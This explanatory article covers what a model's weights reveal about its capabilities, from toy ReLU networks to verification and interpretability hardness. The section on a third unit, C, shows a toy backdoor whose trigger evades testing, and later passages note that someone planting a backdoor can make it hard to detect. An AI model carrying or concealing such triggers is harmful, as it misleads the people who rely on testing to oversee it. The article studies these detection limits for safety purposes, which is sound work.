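# What a neural network's weights reveal about its capabilities and hidden behaviour

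## What a file of weights contains

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions with a list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Chatbots, image generators and coding assistants all run on such networks, and the largest have hundreds of billions of weights or more. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's outputs fit a large body of examples. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

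Many developers publish their models' weights as downloadable files. The file and the program that runs it together determine what the model will compute for any input. The weights may therefore reveal what the model can do, including things the developer never mentioned or noticed. People can work out what a network with a dozen weights does by reading them, sometimes better than by testing it. Nobody can do this for a large language model (a network that produces text), so researchers have developed indirect methods, which answer only some questions.

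### A network small enough to read

Suppose a network should take two numbers, x1 and x2, and return the distance between them. Two hidden units, which sit between the input and the output, are enough. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the products and a constant called its bias, and applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an outgoing weight and adds up the products.

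| Unit | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Bias | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Unit A computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and unit B computes ReLU(x2 − x1). At most one of these differences is positive, so the two outputs always add up to |x1 − x2|, the distance between x1 and x2.

A file of weights for this network would hold these eight numbers, since people usually count biases as weights. The numbers are no use without the architecture, which specifies how many units there are, where each number goes and what function each unit applies. A network with the same eight numbers but a different architecture would compute something else.

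A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. For the input (7, 3), unit A receives 4 and returns 4, unit B receives −4 and returns 0, and the network outputs 4. The intermediate numbers, 4 and 0, are called activations. Activations depend on the input. For (3, 7) they are 0 and 4, although the weights are the same.

### The same thing at the size of a language model

A language model needs an extra step at each end, because its input and output are text. A tokenizer, which usually comes as a separate file, cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of weights for each token and passes these lists through its layers. Most current models use an architecture called the transformer. Its attention mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the step at hand (Bengio, Clare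 and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The model then produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass for the next one.

OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with about 7 billion weights, has 32 layers and a hidden size of 4096, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). The hidden size is the length of the list of activations that represents each token between layers. A square matrix that turns one such list into another has 4096 × 4096 entries, or about 16.8 million.

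### How training sets the numbers

Training starts from roughly random weights and corrects them. Suppose unit A's outgoing weight were 0.8 instead of 1. The network would then return 3.2 for (7, 3), when the right answer is 4. The training program measures the error with a loss, such as the squared error, which is 0.64 here. It then calculates the slope of the loss with respect to the weight, which is 2 × (3.2 − 4) × 4 = −6.4. The slope is negative, so increasing the weight slightly reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.01, the weight goes up by 0.064 to 0.864, and the output rises to 3.456. Real training does this for all the weights at once, on a very large number of examples.

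Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail, in *Olmo 3*, how they trained a model of 32 billion weights. The model first learned to predict text from 5.5 trillion tokens. It then trained on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and on another 100 billion to accustom it to long documents. These stages took about 47 days. Post-training took another nine days or so, during which the model learned from worked examples, from pairs of better and worse answers, and from rewards for correct results. The 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Every stage changed the same set of weights, and the final file contains no record of which stage changed which weight.

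Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller dataset, such as medical notes or conversations in a particular style. It changes the weights but not the architecture. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives the weight difference, which contains everything that fine-tuning changed.

To avoid storing a full set of new weights for every variant, developers often use a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. For one of the 4096 × 4096 matrices, W, the developer leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, P with 4096 rows and 16 columns and Q with 16 rows and 4096 columns. The program then uses W + PQ in place of W. PQ is the same size as W, but P and Q together have only 131,072 entries, under 1% of the number in W. However, PQ can change the layer's output in at most 16 independent directions. People often publish the adapter by itself, and users add it to a copy of the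 parent model.

### Different numbers, same function

The toy network also shows why two files can't simply be compared number by number. Swapping units A and B, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, swaps the rows of the table but doesn't change the output for any input.

Rescaling the weights can also leave the function unchanged. If we multiply A's incoming weights by 5, to get 5 and −5, we can compensate by dividing its outgoing weight by 5, to get 0.2. For (7, 3), the activation of A is now 20 instead of 4, but 20 × 0.2 is still 4.

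Mathematicians call such changes parameter symmetries. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) writes θ for all the weights and f_θ for the function they produce. In this notation, a rule φ for changing weights is a symmetry when f_θ(x) = f_φ(θ)(x) for all weights θ and every input x. If a unit has a bias, the rescaling has to include it. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) multiplies the incoming weights and bias by α and divides the outgoing weights by α, for any positive α.

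A hidden layer of d ReLU units has d! possible orders and d scaling factors that can be chosen freely without changing the network's output, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). For 100 units, there are about 10^158 orders. Reordering works with any activation function. Rescaling works for ReLU because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) when α is positive, but it fails for common alternatives such as sigmoid and tanh, which flatten out for large inputs. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists other changes that preserve the output. For example, in every language model, adding the same constant to all the scores before softmax leaves the probabilities unchanged.

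The size of a single weight in a ReLU network therefore means little by itself, because rescaling can change it while preserving the product of the weights along each path from input to output. For example, weights of 1 and 1 can become 5 and 0.2. It also follows that subtracting the weights of two separately trained networks gives mostly noise, even if the networks compute nearly the same thing. Han and colleagues describe methods that first look for the reordering of units that best aligns the two networks. This problem usually doesn't arise between a fine-tuned model and its parent, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and units normally keep their places.

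### A unit that testing does not reach

If we add a third unit, C, with incoming weights 1 and 1, bias −1999 and outgoing weight 1000, it computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1999).

Testing the network on every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 100 gives 10,201 correct answers out of 10,201, because the inputs never sum to more than 200 and unit C always returns zero. But the inputs (1200, 800) sum to 2000, so unit C returns 1. Its outgoing weight multiplies that by 1000, and the network outputs 1400 instead of 400. For (1500, 1500), it outputs 1,001,000 instead of 0.

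Someone reading the weights, now twelve in all, can find this in a minute. The row for C shows that the unit contributes exactly when x1 + x2 is above 1999, so the reader doesn't have to guess an input that reveals the fault. More training on inputs from 0 to 100 would not remove it. C returns zero for all of those inputs, and slightly changing its weights doesn't affect the output, so every slope is zero and the plain training rule above leaves the unit unchanged.

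Unit C is an example of hidden behaviour, behaviour that ordinary use and testing do not show. If someone put it there on purpose, it is a backdoor, and the input feature that switches it on (here, a sum above 1999) is the trigger. If it is an unintended leftover of training, it is not a backdoor. The twelve numbers are identical in both cases. Backdoors are a particular worry for published models. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such models often go through several rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in different countries, and that a single participant can introduce harmful behaviour.

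The tester has black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, while the reader has white-box access, which covers the full description of the model, including its weights. Companies that offer a model only through a website or a programming interface give their customers only black-box access. Some also let customers fine-tune a model on the company's machines, so customers can change the weights without seeing them.

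A capability differs from a behaviour. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". For judging what a model might be made to do, it is useful to include a broad range of conditions. A model then has a capability if it can perform the task under some suitable prompt, with some set of tools, or after modest further training, even if it doesn't do so by default. For example, a model that declines to write computer viruses but writes working ones after a few hours of fine-tuning has the capability. Bringing out such performance is called elicitation. A capability can be hidden simply because nobody has tried the right prompt, without any trigger or ill will.

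### Why reading stops working

Unit C was easy to find for reasons that do not apply to large models. The most obvious difference is the number of weights. At one per second, a person would need about 220 years to read 7 billion of them. A computer can scan the file in minutes, however, and the greater obstacle is that there is no way to look up what each weight means.

Each weight in the toy network is easy to interpret because its inputs, x1 and x2, are known. In the twentieth layer of a language model, a weight multiplies an unlabelled activation produced by the nineteen layers below. To work out what would make a unit active, one has to know what its inputs represent, which depends on what their own inputs represent, and so on back to the text.

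Units also take part in more than one computation. Suppose the toy network should return the larger of its two inputs as well as the distance between them. The larger input equals x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), so the designer can reuse unit A and, if the inputs are never negative, needs only one more unit to carry x2 through. Unit A then contributes to both outputs, and changing its incoming weights to correct one will disturb the other. In a trained language model, no designer assigns units to computations. A typical unit contributes a little to a great many computations, each of which is spread over a great many units. Unlike C, a trigger condition in such a model need not have its own row. It may exist only as a small effect on the weights in thousands of rows that are also used for ordinary computations.

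Another difference is that the reader of the toy network knew the correct answer was |x1 − x2|, so they could see that C did not belong. Nobody has a formula for the correct reply to an arbitrary question, so even a perfect description of part of a language model would leave open whether that part belongs.

### What a release includes and leaves out

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A typical release has the final weights, a short file that specifies the architecture, the tokenizer, code for running the model, a licence, and a model card, which contains the developer's description and test results. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, notes that such releases usually lack the training code, the training data or a full account of it, and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved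 during training. Ettinger and colleagues published all of these for Olmo 3.

| Item | Typical open-weight release | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture, tokenizer, code to run the model | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | Yes |
| Training data | No, or a partial description | Yes, including the exact mix of tokens |
| Training logs | No | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | Yes, from every stage |

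The missing items matter because the final weights show the model only at the end of training. With checkpoints, a researcher can see when an ability appeared. The brain-activity study used ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from just after the first billion tokens of training to about four trillion. The researchers chose this model because they knew of no better one under 10 billion weights with enough checkpoints. If the training data is available, a researcher can also look for the passages that taught the model something. Releases this extensive still appear. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) says the developers of that model, which has 16 billion weights, published checkpoints from every major stage along with the code and data mixtures.

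They are not what most people download, though. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The two figures cover rather different kinds of models, since the popular models of the earlier period were small (217 million weights on average) and mostly classified or indexed text. Still, 2025 was the first year in which downloads of models without disclosed data exceeded downloads of models that qualify as open source.

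In software, "open source" means that users get the source code, in the form a programmer would choose for making changes, and are free to use, study, modify and share it. The press often applies the term to any downloadable model. Meta's Llama models do not qualify as open source because of their licence restrictions and because Meta released no training code, as Bengio and colleagues note. For AI, the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires the weights, the training code, the code that prepared the data, all the data that the developer may legally share, and a detailed description of any data it may not share, such as patient records.

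*AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (Schneier on Security, 2024) objects to that exception. It argues that data is what programs a neural network, so data is its source code, and a definition that permits secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies that people who modify a model don't generally go back to its original data. That seems right, since anyone who wants to adapt a 32-billion-weight model will start from the weights and a few thousand new examples rather than spend millions of dollars training on 5.5 trillion tokens. But the Open Source Initiative also grants that training data is important for studying a model, which is what someone who wants to know what is in the weights is doing. For that person, an open-weight release without data is closer to a compiled program. It is complete and can be run and measured in any way, but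 it doesn't include the material from which it was made.

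## Why fixing a model's behaviour does not make it known

There is a simple argument that anyone who has a model's weights should be able to find out everything about it:

1. The weights and the architecture determine the model's output for every input.
2. Whoever has them therefore has everything that determines the model's behaviour.
3. So that person can know all of the model's capabilities and hidden behaviours.

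In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) accepts that a model's weights fix its behaviour and asks why researchers don't simply train a second network to turn weights into an interpretation. The weights almost fix the behaviour on their own, and they fix it fully when combined with some other information. Even then, the behaviour isn't necessarily known, because a person can have all the information that settles a question and still have no practical way to work out the answer.

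### What else the output depends on

The program that runs a language model can always pick the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample one at random according to the model's probabilities. With sampling, the same prompt can lead to different replies. This is only a small problem for the argument, since the weights still fix the probabilities and the program can record the random numbers it used.

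Computers also store activations with a limited number of digits and round the result of each operation, so the order of additions can change the sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives a result that also rounds down to 1. The order of additions inside a language model varies with the type of processor, the number of processors and the number of prompts they handle at once.

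These differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the model then predicted every later token from different preceding text.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so that standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, it was about one percentage point. The variation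 on AIME'24 disappeared when the researchers used 32-bit numbers.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, kept the hardware the same and changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format. Across six models, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text. For one model with 3 billion weights, the change turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on 19% of school-level mathematics problems. On programming tasks, the wording often changed without affecting measured ability. The same model produced identical text for only 26.2% of these tasks, but its programs passed or failed alike on 97.6% of them.

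A model's behaviour also depends on the software around it. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) list parts that a commercial chatbot may have besides a language model, such as a hidden system prompt (instructions that the provider puts before the user's text), filters, web search and customisation based on earlier conversations. A language model with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same weights without one. Someone who had only such a chatbot's weights could not be sure of reproducing its replies. But users of an open-weight model choose the surrounding software themselves, and Michaelov and colleagues conclude that this is enough to study the model separately from any product.

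The first claim is therefore true if the list of ingredients also includes the number format, the hardware, the order of operations, the decoding rule with its random numbers, and the full input, including whatever the tools return. Du and colleagues confirmed part of this by showing that repeated runs were identical to the last bit when the format was fixed and the usual reproducibility settings were on. But the longer list makes the conclusion harder to reach, because knowing a model's capabilities now means knowing what it does across a huge range of prompts, tools and other conditions.

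### Having the numbers and working out what follows

A 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes determines both of them. Anyone can check a proposed pair with a single multiplication, but no published method would find the pair in a reasonable time on an existing computer. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody knows the answer.

Someone with a model's weights is in a similar position. They can compute the output for any input they think of, but a hidden behaviour may depend on an input they haven't thought of, and they can't try every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^10, or about 9.8 × 10^46, possible prompts of ten tokens, roughly the length of a short sentence. A cluster that ran 10,000 prompts per second would take three days to run every two-token prompt, about 400 years to run every three-token prompt, and about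 3 × 10^35 years to run every ten-token prompt. Many current models accept prompts of 100,000 tokens or more.

This rules out exhaustive testing but not reasoning about the weights. One row of weights was enough to expose the faulty unit in the toy network. Whether anything similar can work for larger networks is a computational question, and there are mathematical results on it.

### Checking a property without trying every input

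We might ask, for example, whether a network of ReLU units can ever output more than 100 when every input is between 0 and 1. Each ReLU unit is either on, and passes its value through, or off, and returns zero. If we assume which units are on and which are off, the whole network reduces to additions and multiplications by constants. The question then becomes a set of linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly. A single such calculation covers infinitely many inputs, but n units have 2^n combinations of on and off, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

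Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that no method can avoid this growth in every case, because the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is easy to check, and that a fast method for finding solutions would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems, for which nobody has found one. A fast method is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for these problems, although nobody has proved it.

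Their argument turns a well-known puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0. For each condition it computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

where q1, q2 and q3 are 1 if the corresponding option holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, q3 is 1 − c. If at least one option holds, the sum is 1 or more, the ReLU returns 0 and the result is 1. If none holds, the result is 0. The last unit adds up the results. For a puzzle with 50 conditions, the network can therefore output 50 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could quickly tell which outputs any ReLU network can reach would quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle as well. (Inputs to a network can also be fractions, so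 the full construction has extra units that force them to be close to 0 or 1.)

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in this proof and repaired them. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output and, separately, for networks whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative number, zero and one positive number). The difficulty comes from the ReLU units, because the problem becomes fast to solve if there is a fixed limit on their number.

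Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified real networks. Their program, Reluplex, chooses between on and off for a unit only when it has to. They applied it to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLU units. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the output is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is straight ahead. The proofs for one such property took about 52,000 choices in total, far fewer than the 2^300 possible on-off combinations in each network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

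Reluplex did not prove some of the other properties. It ran out of time on one, that the network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. Another was false, and Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the table of correct advice it was supposed to reproduce. A third was false for 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and that the property needed correcting.

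A language model is much further from what such programs can handle. It has hundreds of thousands of hidden units rather than 300, and its attention mechanism multiplies activations together, so fixing which units are on would not reduce it to linear inequalities. The properties people care about are also hard to write down, because "the reply would help someone build a weapon" is not a precise condition like "the output is below 100".

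### Finding the part that produces a behaviour

Instead of verifying a property, a researcher might look for the part of the network that produces a given behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain behaviour by the computations of a network's parts, call such a part a circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard it is to find various kinds of circuits in multi-layer perceptrons, plain layered networks that also form a large part of every transformer.

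One question is whether a network has a circuit of at most a given number of neurons that, by itself, gives the same output as the whole network on a particular input. This problem is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit is hard. Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty. If the usual assumptions about hard problems are right, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest size.

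An explanation of a network that holds for one input may not hold for all inputs, so it can miss hidden behaviour. For example, a circuit that left out the toy network's faulty unit would match the full network on every test input but not on larger ones. Researchers have also found circuits in real networks that match the model on a test set but not on other inputs.

Some easier problems are still useful to solve, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit. Adolfi and colleagues define this as a circuit that reproduces the output on a given input and has at least one neuron whose removal changes that output. It may also contain any number of superfluous neurons. To find one, a researcher can switch off neurons one after another until the output changes. The circuit consists of the neurons that were on just before the change, including the last one switched off. Existing programs for automatic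 circuit discovery work in much this way. Adolfi and colleagues point out that this helps explain why the programs often find something interesting, and why their circuits can be unnecessarily large or fail on new inputs.

### What hardness implies for a trained network

These worst-case results describe how the work grows over a whole family of networks, including networks built from a difficult puzzle, so they don't show that any particular trained network is difficult to analyse. 3-SAT is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely use programs that solve very large puzzles of this kind, because the puzzles that come up in practice tend to have structure that the programs can exploit. Reluplex also benefited from such structure, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some of their circuit problems into these puzzles for this reason.

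Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained language models might have helpful structure of this sort, but think the evidence so far is against it, because the available search methods often disagree with one another and return circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour. That evidence seems fairly weak, since poor methods would also fail in these ways on networks that were easy to analyse. Researchers have proved guarantees about a few very small trained transformers, which is encouraging but is little evidence that the same can be done for large ones.

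If the standard assumptions hold, the hardness results rule out a general method that is both fast and correct for every network. This matters most when someone has tried to make a network difficult to inspect. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a computationally hard case, but someone who plants a backdoor has a motive to create one and can use cryptography to do it.

### Where Rice's theorem applies

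People sometimes cite a stronger result, Rice's theorem, to argue that nobody can ever know what a network will do. The theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

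No algorithm can always tell whether a program ever prints "hello", because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem. Given any program P, we could delete its printing instructions and add an instruction to print "hello" after P finishes. The new program would print "hello" if and only if P finishes, so the algorithm could be used to determine whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

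The theorem applies to programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory. A fixed network with a maximum input length can do neither. It has finitely many possible inputs, and each forward pass ends after a known number of steps, so a computer could in principle list every output. Every question about those outputs is therefore decidable, meaning that some algorithm always answers it correctly, but listing them all would take too long to be practical.

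For transformers, the boundary depends on input length and number format. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can always tell if an encoder accepts at least one input. The encoders it covers read a text and return a verdict, such as whether the text is spam.

| Permitted inputs | Precision of the numbers | Does an algorithm exist? |
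|---|---|---|
| Up to a maximum length | Any | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete or harder |
| Any length | Fixed number of bits | Yes, but it can take exponential time or more |
| Any length | Bits increase with the length of the input, or have no limit | No |

Real models use a fixed number of bits, so they belong in the first two rows, where the problem is decidable but can still be impractical to solve. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) shows that a transformer whose size grows only moderately with a number N can count up to 2^(2^N), so the shortest input that a small transformer accepts can be extremely long. For N = 10, the count reaches about 10^308. This kind of hidden behaviour is harmless because nobody could feed such an input to a real model, but a checker that has to cover inputs of every length can't ignore it. The proofs also depend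 on rounding, since Bergsträßer and colleagues note that their results assume a fixed order of arithmetic operations.

A model that generates text is different because it can use its own output as memory. Sälzer and colleagues cite proofs that transformers with an encoder and a decoder are Turing-complete, meaning that with unlimited text and precision they can carry out any computation a program can. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026) cites a proof that transformers with softmax attention, the usual kind, are also Turing-complete. Rice's theorem does apply to such systems.

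Long output alone doesn't make the theorem apply, however. Suppose a model uses greedy decoding and its context holds only the last n tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are at most 50,000^n different contexts, so the model must eventually stop or begin to repeat itself. In principle, a checker could wait for that. Tools remove this limit if they give the model unlimited storage that it can write to and read back. For example, we could ask a model with a code interpreter to run a program and report when it finishes. Deciding whether it will ever report is then the halting problem. Actual computers have finite storage, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to them either, but a hard disk has far too many possible states for a checker to wait for a repeat.

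### How engineers manage with ordinary software

Rice's theorem also applies to the idealised versions of word processors and aircraft control software, and engineers still know a good deal about those. The theorem rules out a method that answers correctly for every program, but it allows methods that sometimes answer "don't know", which engineers use routinely. A type checker, for instance, rejects some programs that would have run without error, but it guarantees that the programs it accepts are free of certain errors. Sälzer and colleagues note that their undecidability results for transformers also allow incomplete methods, and that the existing methods for verifying transformers are incomplete.

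Testing can also provide real knowledge. If 100,000 prompts drawn at random from a model's everyday use cause no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 prompts of that kind cause one. That may be all a company needs to know before it uses the model to sort its mail, but it provides no assurance about a trigger phrase that ordinary users never type.

So the hardness results don't rule out learning something useful from weights. But comparing neural networks to ordinary software makes them seem somewhat easier to analyse than they are. Programmers divide their code into parts with separate jobs, limit how the parts affect one another, and usually have some description of what the program should do. Researchers could at least check the collision-avoidance networks against a table of correct advice. A closer comparison is with engineers who take apart an unfamiliar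 computer virus from its compiled code. They often succeed without a description of its purpose, but they have a manual that defines every instruction the processor can carry out. There is no such manual for the units of a language model.

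## What statistics of the weights show about ability and training history

The easiest facts to get from a file of weights are the number of weights and the architecture they fit. Both limit what a model can do. A model with no input layer for images can't describe a photograph, and a very small network can't do well on a hard task. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) encountered the size limit in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*. They trained about 30,000 networks, each with 4,970 weights, to sort greyscale pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as ships and frogs. The best network got 56% of new pictures right. The smallest networks they knew of that got more than 90% right had around a million weights, and also had the advantage of colour.

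However, size doesn't show how close a model comes to its limit. All 30,000 networks had the same architecture and differed only in their training settings, and the most common result was about 10%, the same as guessing. Training data can matter just as much. Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020) point out in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* that OpenAI's early language models GPT and GPT2-small have the same architecture and number of layers, but OpenAI trained GPT2-small on more and better text, and it writes much better.

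The files of such models can differ only in the values of their weights. One way to use these values without working out what each weight does is to reduce them to a few summary statistics and check whether those statistics correlate with something measurable, such as accuracy.

### Predicting accuracy from 56 numbers

Unterthiner and colleagues did this with about 120,000 networks, 30,000 for each of four image datasets. They chose each network's training settings at random, including the learning rate (the step size), the spread of the starting weights and the share of the training images to use. They then computed seven statistics for each layer's weights, and the same seven for its biases: the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three quartiles. Each network has four layers, so this gave 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers per network.

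The researchers fed these numbers into a predictor made of gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees that each correct some of the error left by the earlier ones. Each tree applies a few tests, such as whether the largest bias in the last layer is above 0.1. The researchers trained the predictor on 15,000 networks in each collection and tested it on the others. It made its predictions without using any pictures or running the networks.

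The researchers measured success with R², which compares the predictor's squared errors with those from always guessing the average accuracy. An R² of 0 means the predictor is no better than that guess, and 1 means it makes no errors.

| Input to the predictor | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 statistics | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| All 4,970 weights | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.971 |
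| Training settings only | 0.918 | 0.924 | 0.934 | 0.935 |

The statistics worked better than the full list of weights, even though they are computed from that list. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest that the predictor couldn't easily learn to compute quartiles, which requires sorting, and that it needs fewer examples to learn from 56 inputs than from 4,970.

It's only partly clear what the predictor relies on. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained with the Adam or RMSProp algorithm, the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in every network that performed near chance and above 0.1 in all the others. The biases all started at zero, so a small maximum probably means that training never made progress. Since a large share of the networks failed this way, a good part of the high R² probably comes from separating failed runs from successful ones, which is much easier than choosing between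 two good networks.

A predictor trained on one collection of networks estimated accuracy poorly on another, partly because accuracy on digits is generally much higher than on CIFAR-10. It still ranked the networks in roughly the right order. Unterthiner and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Between collections, τ ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, and 0.60 means 80% of pairs were in the right order. They also took a predictor trained on the small CIFAR-10 networks and applied it to 216 much larger networks, called ResNets, using statistics of the last layer only. For three widths of ResNet, τ was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32. A τ of 0.28 means 64% of pairs were in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

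The experiment was one of the first in weight-space learning, a field that treats trained networks as data. Han and colleagues describe later predictors that account for the fact that reordering a network's units doesn't change what it computes, and others that avoid the problem by running each network on chosen inputs. Transfer between architectures remains difficult. These methods also need many trained networks to learn from, and few exist for the transformer, the architecture behind language models. One collection of small image networks has over 1.7 million sets of weights, whereas the transformer collection Han and colleagues describe has ten pretrained image models and 240 fine-tuned versions.

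### The eigenvalues of a weight matrix

Martin and Mahoney developed a different statistic, which doesn't have to be learned from a collection of networks. A weight matrix stretches some input directions more than others. For example, the matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) triples the first input and leaves the second unchanged. Its stretch factors are 3 and 1, and their squares, 9 and 1, are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. If W is 4096 × 4096, WᵀW has 4,096 eigenvalues.

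In a large matrix of random numbers, the eigenvalues stay within a limited range. Training tends to stretch some directions very strongly, which adds a long tail of large eigenvalues. Martin and Mahoney describe this tail with a power law,

ρ(λ) ∼ λ^(−α),

where ρ(λ) is how densely the eigenvalues lie near the value λ. If α is 2, eigenvalues are a quarter as dense near 20 as near 10. If α is 4, they are a sixteenth as dense. A small α therefore means a heavy tail. In their theory, a heavy tail is a sign that the layer has picked up a lot of structure from the data, and an α well above 6 suggests a layer that has learned little.

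There is a simple way to estimate α, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*. Take the k largest eigenvalues, and call the next one below them λ₀. Then

α = 1 + k / (sum of ln(λ/λ₀) over the k largest eigenvalues).

Suppose λ₀ is 1 and the four largest eigenvalues are 2, 4, 8 and 16. Their logarithms add up to 6.93, so α is 1 + 4/6.93, or about 1.6. If the four largest were 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, the sum would be 0.95 and α would be about 5.2. Multiplying the whole matrix by 5 multiplies every eigenvalue by 25, but doesn't change their ratios or α.

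Without access to the training or test data, Martin and colleagues computed α for the layers of hundreds of published models, mostly for images, and compared the results with accuracies that others had reported. Their main score, weighted alpha, is the average over layers of each layer's α times the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue. Lower scores are supposed to indicate better models. Weighted alpha correctly ranked the models within each of two series, five ResNets and four DenseNets. For 19 ResNets trained on a smaller dataset, its rank correlation with accuracy had a magnitude of 0.89.

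These series are an easy test, though. Four models fall into the right order by chance once in 24 tries. In each of the main series, the deepest model was the most accurate and the shallowest was the least accurate, so counting layers would have identified the best and the worst just as well. A wider comparison covered 108 models, but its summary included only architectures in which the score rose with the test error, as the theory predicts, so it can't show how often the method fails.

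GPT and GPT2-small are a harder test because they have the same number of layers. Weighted α was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small, which wrongly ranks GPT as the better model. Some of GPT's layers have unusually small largest eigenvalues, which lowered its score. The plain average of α ranks the two correctly. GPT has many layers with an α above 6, some as high as 12, while GPT2-small has none above 6. But the plain average hardly distinguishes the larger GPT2 models from one another, at 3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for extra large.

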